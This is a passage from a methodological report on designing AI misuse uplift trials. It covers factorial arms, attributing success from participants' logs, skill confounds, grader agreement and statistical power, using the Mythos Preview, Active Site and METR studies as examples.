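| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 among people with the model would be notable, but the average with Mythos Preview was not that low. The company reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than people with only the internet. Because Anthropic gave the models search and research tools in its uplift trials, this comparison does not separate Mythos Preview's contribution from that of the tools.

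Comparing the two models better isolates Mythos Preview's contribution. People who used it made an average of 2.3 fewer critical failures than people who used Opus 4.6, and the effect of the research tools should largely cancel out if both groups had the same ones. However, Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview version as "helpful-only", meaning it had no safeguards. If Opus 4.6 kept its safeguards, refusals could explain part of the gap.

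The 2.3 failures are also the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. No arm had both models, so the study did not measure the gain from adding Mythos Preview to a toolkit that already has Opus 4.6. In the open-weight example, replacing the open-weight model with M would add 10 points (from 30% to 40%), while keeping it and including M as well would add 15.

Anthropic also lists an earlier trial in which ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. This does not show that Opus 4.5 was more helpful, because the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three and had their own control group of 11 people. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

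Anthropic ran the agents to find out whether wider access to tools would overcome problems it had seen when people used the model. The agents averaged 4.0, close to the 4.3 of people with Mythos Preview, but the agents had more tools and no human participant. A factorial design would have varied these two factors separately.

| | Search and research tools | Expanded tools |
|---|---|---|
| People with Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Not tested |
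| Mythos Preview as an agent | Not tested | 4.0 |

The small difference could mean that neither change mattered much, or that two larger effects mostly cancelled out. If the expanded tools prevented 1.5 failures and the absence of a person caused 1.2, the average would still fall from 4.3 to 4.0. Running the agent with only the search and research tools would show how much the expanded tools help an agent. Giving people the expanded tools would show how much the tools help human users, which matters more for measuring uplift. Running both arms would also let Anthropic estimate the interaction, or whether the expanded tools help an agent more than they help a person.

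Separating Mythos Preview's contribution from that of the search and research tools would require two different arms. One would give people the internet and Mythos Preview without the tools, and the other would give them the tools without Mythos Preview. If the tools need a language model to operate them, that second cell of the factorial design may be impossible to test. Researchers could instead run the tools with an open-weight model, which would also show what attackers could do if Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

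## Attributing success to a model from participants' logs

Extra arms are expensive, so researchers also look for a model's contribution in the logs of participants who had the full toolkit. These logs can show where a participant's information came from, but they are much weaker evidence of what the participant would have done without the model. If a participant asks a model which chemical to use, gets the right answer and then uses that chemical, it seems reasonable to credit the model, but the participant might have chosen the same chemical without it.

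### What researchers can record

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, with the model's name | The advice a participant received | Whether the participant read or believed it |
| Searches and page visits | The sources a participant opened | What the participant learned from them |
| Files and laboratory notebooks | What the participant did | Where the idea came from |
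| Timestamps | The order of events | Thinking away from the screen |
| Interim answers | When an answer changed | Why it changed |
| Requests for materials | Choices made before practical work | Which materials the participant then used |

Active Site collected most of these in its laboratory trial. It kept chat logs, search histories and notebooks, and used software to track which applications and documents people had open. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At that rate, 77 people would have sent roughly 65,000 prompts over about 37 sessions each. In the account METR published, one of the trial's authors lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages as a problem future trials still have to solve.

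Zhang and colleagues asked participants at regular intervals (every 30 minutes, according to Scale AI) for their best answer so far, their confidence in it and their notes. These records showed changes that could not be seen from final scores alone. On most task sets, the scores of people with models rose as they worked, while the scores of people without models barely changed. On the long virology task, scores with models fell slightly over time.

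Surveys are a poor substitute for logs. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories, and found that people were often unaware that they were handing over personal judgements to AI, such as whether to quit a job. Participants in an uplift study may be just as unreliable about where an idea came from.

Logs can't capture everything, because people also use what they already know. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that scientists keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. Trial participants could do the same by writing one line at each important decision, but this might make them think more carefully than an attacker would.

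### From a log to an attribution

Researchers can attribute success step by step:

1. Before reading any logs, divide the task into steps with results that a grader can check.
2. For each step, identify the decision that settled the result, and find where the information behind it first appears in the record.
3. Check whether the information was correct.
4. Note whether another source also supplied it, or could have.

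Suppose a participant has to measure the vitamin C in orange juice, a common school experiment. Iodine reacts with vitamin C, so the amount of iodine the juice uses up shows how much vitamin C it contained. The participant has a search engine and two chatbots.

| Step | Source of the deciding information | Correct? | Other sources in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a method | A school website, found by search | Yes | None |
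| Choose a substance that shows when the reaction has finished | Chatbot 1, which suggested starch | Yes | The school website, already open |
| Dilute the iodine | Chatbot 2, which corrected Chatbot 1 | Yes, after the correction | None |
| Recognise the colour change | A video, found by search | Yes | None |
| Calculate the result | Chatbot 2 | Yes | A formula on the school website |

In the dilution step, Chatbot 1 gave 1 ml as the amount of concentrated iodine to use. The participant pasted this answer into Chatbot 2, which gave the correct amount, 10 ml.

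The chatbots supplied the deciding information for three of the five steps. The share of the success credited to them on that basis, 60%, depends on how the researcher divided the task. Splitting the calculation into two steps would raise it to four out of six, or 67%. The share is also not a Shapley value, because calculating one requires the success rate for every combination of tools and this log covers only one combination.

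### Supplying a step and being needed for it

The log supports the claim that Chatbot 1 supplied the choice of starch, but the further claim that the participant would have failed to choose starch without Chatbot 1 is probably false, because the participant already had the answer open in another tab.

Chatbot 2's contribution to the dilution step is harder to judge because the serious error it corrected came from Chatbot 1. Without either chatbot, the participant might have done the sum correctly by hand. With Chatbot 1 alone, the iodine would have been ten times too weak, and the juice would have needed about 100 ml of it instead of 10 ml, which might have revealed the mistake.

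Participants' logs can show which successes used information from a model, but estimating how many people would have succeeded without it requires a control arm. Suppose 70 of 100 people with model M complete a step, and their logs show that M supplied the information for 60 of them. In a control arm of 100 people, 45 complete the step without M. M therefore raised the number of successes by 25, not 60. The 25 is a net figure, since M might have caused 30 additional successes and 5 additional failures.

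Sometimes a model supplies a step but makes the result worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI rarely did, and they were right about a third as often as those without it. An analyst who counted the AI-supplied answers without checking them would wrongly conclude that the AI had helped.

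### Why logs cannot show what would have happened

In a normal trial, participants decide when to use a model, and they often turn to it because they are stuck. Suppose people using search alone complete 80% of easy steps but only 20% of hard ones, and a model would raise their success on hard steps to 40%. If everyone saves the model for hard steps, the logged success rate will be 40% with the model and 80% without it. The model will look harmful even though it doubled the success rate on hard steps.

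This makes one of Active Site's findings difficult to interpret. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Active Site took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also imprecise. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).

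Sources also substitute for each other. People usually stop looking once they have an answer, so a log with no searches doesn't show that searching would have failed.

Early help changes who reaches the later steps. Suppose 40 of 100 people without AI reach the practical work, and 20 of them succeed. With AI, 60 of 100 reach it. The 40 who would have reached it without AI still have 20 successes, and the other 20, who are weaker, have 4. The success rate in the practical work falls from 50% to 40%, although AI made nobody less likely to succeed and total successes rose from 20 to 24.

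Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used a language model to classify investors' questions to an AI assistant, and linked the conversations to their later trades. The conversations showed what investors wanted to know, but Baldinger estimated the assistant's effect from differences in when investors adopted it. The study found that adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

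### Randomising steps and replaying questions

Researchers could have the study's software randomise the tools each time a participant starts a new step, offering search alone, search with one of the two chatbots, or search with both. Because the draw happens after the participant reaches the step, neither skill nor earlier progress can influence it. Researchers could then compare success rates to estimate how much each chatbot adds at that step, for participants who reach it.

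Participants may still remember or have saved advice from a chatbot they can no longer use, which would make that chatbot look less useful than it is. The effects on separate steps also don't add up to the effect on the whole task. If a chatbot raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% on each of two independent steps, the chance of completing both rises from 25% to 49%, a gain of 24 percentage points, although the gains on the two steps sum to 40.

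Replaying logged questions is cheaper because it needs no new participants. Researchers give other models the questions that participants asked at important decisions, along with the conversation before each one. They should ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary. Graders then mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Suppose M answered 40 of 50 logged questions correctly. An open-weight model answers 34 of those 40 correctly, plus 4 of the 10 that M got wrong. Its total of 38 is close to M's 40, so it could have supplied about as much correct advice. Researchers who replayed only the questions M answered correctly would have compared 34 with 40 and exaggerated M's lead.

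A replay can't show what the participant would have done next. A different answer would have led to different follow-up questions, so the method works best for decisions that depend on a single answer. Search engines are harder to replay, because somebody has to choose which results to open and work out what they mean.

### The Active Site trial, step by step

Active Site divided four of the trial's tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and submitting a sample. The AI arm had a higher completion rate than the internet arm on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's shorter summary of the trial counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16. Because Active Site assigned people to the arms at random, this comparison is better evidence of the models' effect than any attribution from logs.

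Still, the lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without completing the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward. If the steps were independent and the models made no difference, a lead on at least 21 would occur about five times in a million. The researchers allowed for the dependence with a statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress.

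The result also depends on how researchers define each step. In the virus task, one step required more than 5% of a participant's cells to produce a fluorescent marker, and the AI arm did better on it. Active Site had also registered a stricter milestone of 25%, which ten people in each arm reached. Active Site notes that differences are easier to detect in results for single tasks and steps, but that these results are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence.

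In the DNA task, participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them. Participants in the AI arm submitted their first requests sooner than those in the internet arm but were about equally likely to request the right materials. The models seem to have helped people act sooner but not choose better, and the transcripts suggest this is because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

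### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

The original analysis made the DNA task look like a problem of manual skill. Sixty people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to request the right ones, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed the participants' timelines and read their conversations with the models.

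The researchers focused on one decision that participants could make entirely on a computer, choosing the right DNA fragments from a set of 17. They expected models to be good at this puzzle, and because it had a known solution, they could check participants' choices against the notebooks. Many participants whom the original analysis had counted as correct had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, so the researchers recounted using the fragments each participant used in their last attempt.

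| Stage, AI arm only | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Assembled the DNA correctly | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), while in the recount, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan did (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a lack of hands-on skill alone.

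If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12, and more than half would still have failed in the laboratory. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with a workable plan.

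The recount covers only the AI arm, so it can't show whether the models caused the wrong choices or just failed to prevent them. Finding out would require the same recount for the internet arm, where 14 people assembled the DNA without a model. It would also help to redo the comparison of material requests between the arms, because the original measure counted people as correct even if they asked for several wrong fragments along with the right ones.

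The transcripts provide more direct evidence about the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong fragments and assembly method. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and answer poorly written questions much better, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for decisions like choosing fragments, where a participant can act directly on a correct answer, but better advice would help less with the manual work.

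### How Zhang and colleagues coded behaviour

Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns across many participants instead of tracing single decisions. They defined 28 behaviours, including deferring to a model, working independently, expressing frustration and running into safeguards. They used language models to search for these behaviours, mostly in participants' free-text responses, and didn't tell the models which condition a response came from. They also ran automated searches for particular words and phrases.

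Access to models increased the share of responses that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67). It had no significant effect on how often participants explained things or did research independently. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the models' benefit than explaining or finding information. But only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explanations of concepts.

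The coding is not enough to determine which view is right. Error correction was more common when participants had models, but the corrections may not have raised their scores. Participants also did better when they deferred more to the models, but they may have deferred more when the answers were good.

Hiding the condition from the annotating models may not have worked either. Responses from people with models were about 38 words longer and more likely to contain step-by-step lists, and Zhang and colleagues think many included text that a model had written. An annotating model could have identified the condition from that style. A chatbot may also have written some of the apparent corrections, which would then have had little connection to what the participant understood.

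### Human graders and model graders

At least two people should grade a sample of the same steps independently, because a simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of a model's answers as correct, and they agree on 90% of the answers. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

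κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, when one grader marks an answer wrong, the other agrees only half the time. The wrong answers matter most for explaining why participants failed, so this would be a serious weakness. Researchers should also measure agreement on where each piece of information came from, which is often less clear than whether it was correct.

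Models can grade far more text than people can, but small error rates can distort the totals. Suppose 10% of the advice in a set of transcripts is wrong, and a model grader catches 90% of the wrong advice but also flags 15% of the correct advice. It will flag 22.5% of all the advice (9% + 13.5%), more than twice the true rate. False alarms like these probably explain the refusals that Zhang and colleagues' automated coding recorded for people who had no models.

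If experts grade a random sample by hand, researchers can estimate the model grader's error rates and correct the total. They need to do this separately for each arm, because the grader may make different mistakes on long, chatbot-like text. Letting the tested model grade its own advice is also risky, because it may repeat the error that produced a wrong answer.

### Privacy and hazardous transcripts

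Detailed logs can reveal a lot about participants. In its trial, which an ethics board approved, Active Site gave people separate laptops and phones, which helped to keep their private activity out of the records. Each person also had a random code for submitting samples and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for everyday use, partly so that staff could not work out who was in which arm. But a pseudonym does not protect people who type identifying details into a chatbot, so researchers also need to remove those details from the transcripts.

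Publishing the transcripts from a misuse study would let outsiders check the attributions, but the transcripts may contain dangerous information that could help an attacker. Researchers can instead publish the list of steps, the grading rules, the totals and the level of agreement between graders, and let independent experts regrade a sample in a secure setting.

Participants should know what researchers are recording, but people who expect someone to read their conversations may be less willing to try to get around a model's safeguards. The logs would then understate how much help a determined attacker could get from the same model.

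## Participants' skill, training and time as confounds

A larger toolkit changes which tools participants can use, how much they have to learn, and how much time they have left for the task. A factorial trial varies only which tools are available, so its results can mislead if participants with more tools spend half their time learning them or never learn them at all.

### Two kinds of skill

Subject expertise is knowledge and skill in the task's field, such as virology or network security. Tool proficiency is the ability to get good work out of the tools, which includes choosing the right one, prompting it well and noticing a bad answer. A tester may have either skill without the other. A virologist, for example, may never have used a chatbot. The two skills overlap, because noticing a bad answer often takes knowledge of the subject.

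Either kind of skill can play three different roles in a study.

| Role | Subject expertise | Tool proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Confound: differs between arms for a reason other than the tested model | By chance, more biologists end up in the treatment arm | Only the treatment arm gets lessons in using AI |
| Moderator: changes how much the model helps | Biologists ask better questions and gain more | Practised users gain more than beginners |
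| Part of the effect: comes from using the model | Participants learn biology from the model | Participants get better at using the model during the trial |

Researchers should try to remove confounds by assigning participants at random and training them equally. They should measure moderators and report the uplift at each skill level x, which is Y(K + M | x) − Y(K | x). Skill can change both terms. Skill that participants gain from using the model needs no correction. Adjusting for participants' knowledge of biology at the end of a trial would subtract what the model taught them, so researchers should measure both kinds of skill before assignment.

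### Models alone against assisted novices

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the standalone score was 0.605, while assisted novices averaged 0.422. Participants could have done about as well as the model by pasting in each question and copying the answer, so many must have rejected good answers, made them worse, or asked for help in a way that produced worse ones.

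Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices relied on the models too little. Inexperience doesn't fully explain this, because some participants had worked in prompt writing or language model evaluation. Novices also had to choose between models without knowing which was best, whereas researchers can find out by grading the answers. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 0.413, about the same as the average for the models alone (0.411).

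The trial therefore measured how much the models helped these participants, given the way they used them. On written questions, the model's score on its own roughly shows how much users could have gained by deferring to it completely. Laboratory work has no comparable score, because a chatbot can't do the task alone.

### Training before assignment

Active Site gave all 153 participants in its laboratory trial a four-hour course in using language models before assigning them to arms. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the course covered prompt writing, features such as image and document reading, and how to handle invented answers. The exercises used generic examples instead of the study's tasks. Since both arms took the course, it can't explain a difference between them. The drawback was that participants who then had to work without a model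 for eight weeks spent about 300 hours in total on the training.

Prior experience with language models did not detectably change the effect of access (P = 0.12). But Active Site could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. If half of the participants counted as experienced, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in uplift between the two halves would be about ±30 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an important difference.

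Four hours of training did not make every participant a skilled user. Forty percent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a model can help interpret a photograph of cells or unfamiliar equipment. Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to grow cells successfully, but struggling participants may have uploaded the most, just as they may have used the models most overall. The researchers think the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do, and they suggest more intensive and more frequent training in future.

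### Developers and their tools

Researchers running trials with software developers have looked more closely at whether experience with a tool changes its effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks, which 16 developers completed on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which was mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of early 2025.

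Inexperience was an obvious suspect, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. To test such explanations, Becker and colleagues fitted the model

log T = α + β₁A + β₂X + β₃(A × X) + δ log F.

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast, made before random assignment, of how long it would take without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI, and X is 1 if the developer had the experience in question. AI changes the time by a proportion of exp(β₁) − 1 for developers without the experience and exp(β₁ + β₃) − 1 for developers with it. For example, if β₁ were 0.17 and β₃ were −0.40, AI would increase the time by about 19% for inexperienced developers and reduce it by about 20% for experienced ones.

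The data did not show the slowdown reversing with experience. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as it slowed newcomers, and excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference. Practice did not clearly reduce the slowdown during the first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, but after publication a second developer told the researchers that their own reported experience was wrong and that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including both developers reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero.

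Becker and colleagues also warn that heavy users may get worse at working without AI. The measured benefit would then grow because Y(K) falls, even if Y(K + M) stays the same. A misuse trial with internet-only controls could have this problem if it recruits people who no longer do their own searching.

The evidence that subject expertise mattered was somewhat better. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well, although the researchers caution that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. An earlier company trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that developers were about 21% faster with AI. Those who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

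METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). The returning developers' extra practice may explain their result, but the tools had also improved since the first trial, and the new recruits worked on a wider variety of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

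The people and tasks in the experiment had changed too. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Misuse trials could have the same problem if the most proficient AI users refuse to risk being in the control arm or stop trying once they are in it.

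### Supplying an expert operator

Researchers can also raise tool proficiency by pairing each participant with someone who already knows the tools. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such study, a tabletop exercise in which teams planned on paper. The exercise paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

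Two teams included a plant disease specialist and three included a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, though specialists still noticed details the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes.

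In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reported in June, two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

These exercises are too small to show that expertise no longer matters. If expertise made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places among the six teams in June 20% of the time, and specialists would take the top two among the five teams in September 10% of the time. Even a perfect result for the specialists in September would therefore not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

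Every team also had both the model and an operator. Without other arms, nobody can tell how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without AI, or how well the biologists would have used the model themselves. A trial could separate these effects with four arms:

- a biologist with the internet
- a biologist and a skilled researcher with the internet
- a biologist with the internet and the model
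- a biologist and a model expert with the internet and the model

The second arm matters because an extra person can help even without AI.

Participants' own estimates can't replace these arms. Seven of nine participants in the September exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model. But the developers studied by Becker and colleagues believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier finding.

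### When five tools do worse than one

Extra tools can lower performance even if each one is useful. Suppose a task consists of many similar items and each tool takes one hour to learn. Once they have learned their tools, people with one tool complete 4 items an hour and people with five complete 6. In T hours, including learning time, the one-tool arm completes 4 × (T − 1) items and the five-tool arm completes 6 × (T − 5).

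| Total time | One tool | Five tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 items | 30 items | −6 |
| 13 hours | 48 items | 48 items | 0 |
| 20 hours | 76 items | 90 items | +14 |
| 40 hours | 156 items | 210 items | +54 |

In a ten-hour trial, the five-tool arm produces 6 fewer items than the one-tool arm because its members spend half their time learning the tools. If everyone learned the tools before the clock started, the five-tool arm would produce 20 more items in the same ten hours (60 versus 40), although the tools are the same.

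An ablation can mislead for the same reason. Suppose testers have ten hours, including the time they spend learning the tools. Removing one of the five tools cuts the learning time from five hours to four but lowers the working speed from 6 items an hour to 5.7. Testers then complete about 34 items instead of 30, so the removed tool appears harmful even though it speeds up anyone who knows how to use it.

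Participants could avoid the loss by ignoring tools that aren't worth learning, but they may not know which ones those are. The developers in the first METR trial could have worked without AI on every task, but most kept using it.

### Choosing a design

| Choice | What the measured uplift represents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train both arms | Access for people with some training | Controls learn skills they may not be able to use |
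| Train only the treatment arm | Access and training together | The lessons may also teach the subject |
| Supply an expert operator | Access with high proficiency | Controls need a capable second person too |
| Let an agent run the tools | Access with little need for proficiency | The result depends on the agent's software |
| Fix the total hours | Learning and working within a deadline | Favours tools that are quick to learn |
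| Let participants stop | Access, including its effect on persistence | Arms may spend different amounts of time |
| Stratify by proficiency | Access at each level of skill | Requires a skills test and more participants |

Operators differ in skill. If each team has its own, researchers can't separate the effect of the operator's skill from that of the biologist's, so operators should rotate between teams where the tasks allow it. An AI agent is more consistent than a human operator and needs no lessons. If the control arm has other AI models, it should have the same agent software running one of them, or the measured uplift will include the benefit of automation.

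Active Site fixed the total hours and banned study at home. People in the AI arm grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have found a different gap in success rates. Agents make hours harder to count. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

Zhang and colleagues let participants stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since they last recorded an answer. Participants could therefore stop with a wrong answer they believed was right. When they said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 0.45 with models and 0.35 without. Models also made people more confident, which could lead the treatment arm to stop sooner. An attacker might make the same mistake, but one whose experiment visibly failed would probably keep going. Because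 participants recorded answers along the way, researchers can compare the arms after equal amounts of time.

To stratify by proficiency, researchers would give everyone a short practical test on an unrelated task, then randomise separately within each skill level. If they report uplift for each level, readers can estimate the average for groups of attackers with different mixes of skill. For example, if uplift is 5 points for typical users and 30 for skilled ones, the average is 10 points when a fifth of attackers are skilled and 17.5 when half are.

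### Typical users or highly skilled ones

The argument for testing typical users is that they far outnumber expert ones. A model that makes a difficult task possible for ordinary people greatly increases the number of potential attackers. Trials with expert operators would exaggerate this danger if most people never learn to use the model as well as those operators do.

The argument for testing skilled users is that attackers have a reason to practise, and a group can recruit someone who is already good with AI. Typical users also improve over time, so results from beginners go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

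A related dispute is whether participants should be subject experts. People who favour using experts argue that experts will benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can spot errors. By the time a trial finds uplift in novices, the model may have been helping experts for some time. Some past attackers also had expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science.

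Some of Anthropic's evidence supports this view. In chemistry tests, Claude Mythos 5 gave more capability to users with more expertise. Staff with science backgrounds who tested Mythos 5.1 said they had to draw on their own knowledge to ask useful questions. But the larger slowdown on familiar programming tasks and the cyberattack trial by Aguirre and colleagues both suggest that experts can also gain less, because they need less help. Uplift in experts is therefore not a reliable early warning for every task.

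The harm a model adds through each group depends on the group's size and how much the model raises its success rate. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempt an attack, and a model raises success from 0.1% to 0.3% for novices and from 10% to 20% for experts. The model adds two successes among the novices and one among the experts. With 30 experts instead of 10, it would add three among the experts, more than among the novices. A trial would detect the experts' 10-percentage-point gain much more easily than the novices' 0.2-point gain.

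Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and their skills and judgements vary widely. Anthropic reports that when three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Testing each expert both with and without the model reduces the effect of differences in skill. Half of the experts should start with the model, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

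The threat should determine how much subject expertise participants have. Trials for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold should recruit people with a basic technical background, while trials for its novel-weapons threshold need trained scientists. Participants in both should be better than average at using the tools, because a determined attacker can learn to use a chatbot well in far less time than it takes to become a virologist.

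## Statistical power when a study adds arms

Separate arms for each tool, skill level and type of operator need participants, and most uplift studies have few to spare. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. The result is then "no significant difference", which is also the usual result when a model adds nothing.

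### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a share p₁ of controls and a share p₂ of people with the model would succeed at a task. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 7.84. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, halving the gain roughly quadruples n.

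Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 people per arm. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431. The success rate doubles in both cases, but the second comparison requires more than twice as many people.

Most uplift studies are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. McCaslin and colleagues note that long experiments are expensive and hard to organise, and that some organisations may use only their own employees or people with a security clearance.

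The table shows the smallest effect a study could reliably detect if 10% of controls succeeded. Some of these studies measured scores instead of success rates, so the last column is only for comparison.

| People per arm | A study of this size | Success rate needed with the model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts only | 42% |
| 55 | The median study, if it had two equal arms | 31% |
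| 76 | Active Site's laboratory trial | 27% |
| 196 | None of these | 20% |

The formula is unreliable for very small studies, where researchers can count the possible results instead. Three of the five controls at Los Alamos finished the task within two attempts. Even if all five people with o1 had finished, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.44).

Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power at the usual 5% significance level, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 325 people per arm with the stricter power requirement and about 333 with the stricter significance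 level, up from 196. Meeting both takes almost 500.

The case for higher power is stronger for a release decision, because a developer can relax unnecessary safeguards later but cannot recall an open-weight model. However, the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting is too large. A trial with 76 people per arm has 95% power to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but only about 22% power to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%.

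### Why 153 participants left wide intervals

Active Site used pilot simulations to choose the size of its trial. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the three core tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test takes about 75 people per arm. Forecasters in a companion study expected 12% and 27%, and detecting that difference with the same test and power would have taken about 115 per arm.

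The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. One of the trial's authors writes in the account METR published in February 2026 that these results surprised most of the biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), and that several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The author recommends registering predictions before a trial so that readers can see how far the result departs from expectations.

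When successes are rare, the precision of a ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. With a successes in one arm and b in the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/a + 1/b). Active Site had four successes in one arm and five in the other, so the standard error is √(0.25 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67, and the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.7 to the estimate multiplied by 3.7. The researchers used a more accurate method and reported a ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

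The same data give a more informative interval for the difference in percentage points, roughly −10 to +7, which excludes the 15-point gain that forecasters expected. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out a big rise in the share of novices who finish, but not a doubling of a small share. The researchers calculated that, with so few controls succeeding, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 320 people per arm.

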